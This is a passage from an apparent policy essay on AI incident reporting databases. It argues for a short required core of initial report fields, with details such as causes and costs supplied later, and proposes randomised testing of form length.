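The long form might also reduce the number of unspecified records, but losing reports from people who give up halfway through would be worse. An analyst can see a vague record, put limits on its effect and ask the source for more, but has nothing to follow up if the report was never submitted.

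Legal risk can deter companies from reporting, as can a long form. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what a company knew and when, which could help someone suing or prosecuting it. After the visa applications came to light, the White House told AI companies that disclosing incidents was "not optional" but, as Curi and colleagues note, didn't explain what would happen to a company that failed to do so. A company in that position might prefer to report little, and having to give a full account of causes on the first day could discourage it further.

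A short required core can avoid much of this by asking people only for what they are likely to know:

| Who supplies it | Information |
|---|---|
| Reporter, at once | What happened, when, where, which product, who was harmed and how to contact the reporter |
| Database keeper | Identifier, date received, possible duplicates, codes, coder and code version |
| Company, every month | Usage by product, version and country |
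| Company or investigator, later | Causes, safeguards, technical details and final cost |

Every question the reporter answers about the event needs a "don't know" option, and the question about harm also needs "none". Sidhu and colleagues similarly want first reports limited to what reporters can reasonably provide. They suggest that the number of people harmed, and whether the harm can be put right, may have to wait for a follow-up. Dixon and Frase would ask members of the public only for a description of the incident, the AI system and the circumstances.

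A core this short permanently loses some detail, because many reporters will never answer a follow-up and logs may be gone by the time an investigator asks for them. A database that accepts public reports could measure the trade-off by randomly showing half its visitors the short form and the other half a long one, then comparing how many reports arrive and how many are coded "unspecified". This test would be of little use for companies with a legal duty to report, because they have to finish the form whatever its length. A better measure for them is how often they answer "unknown" to questions they could answer from their own logs.
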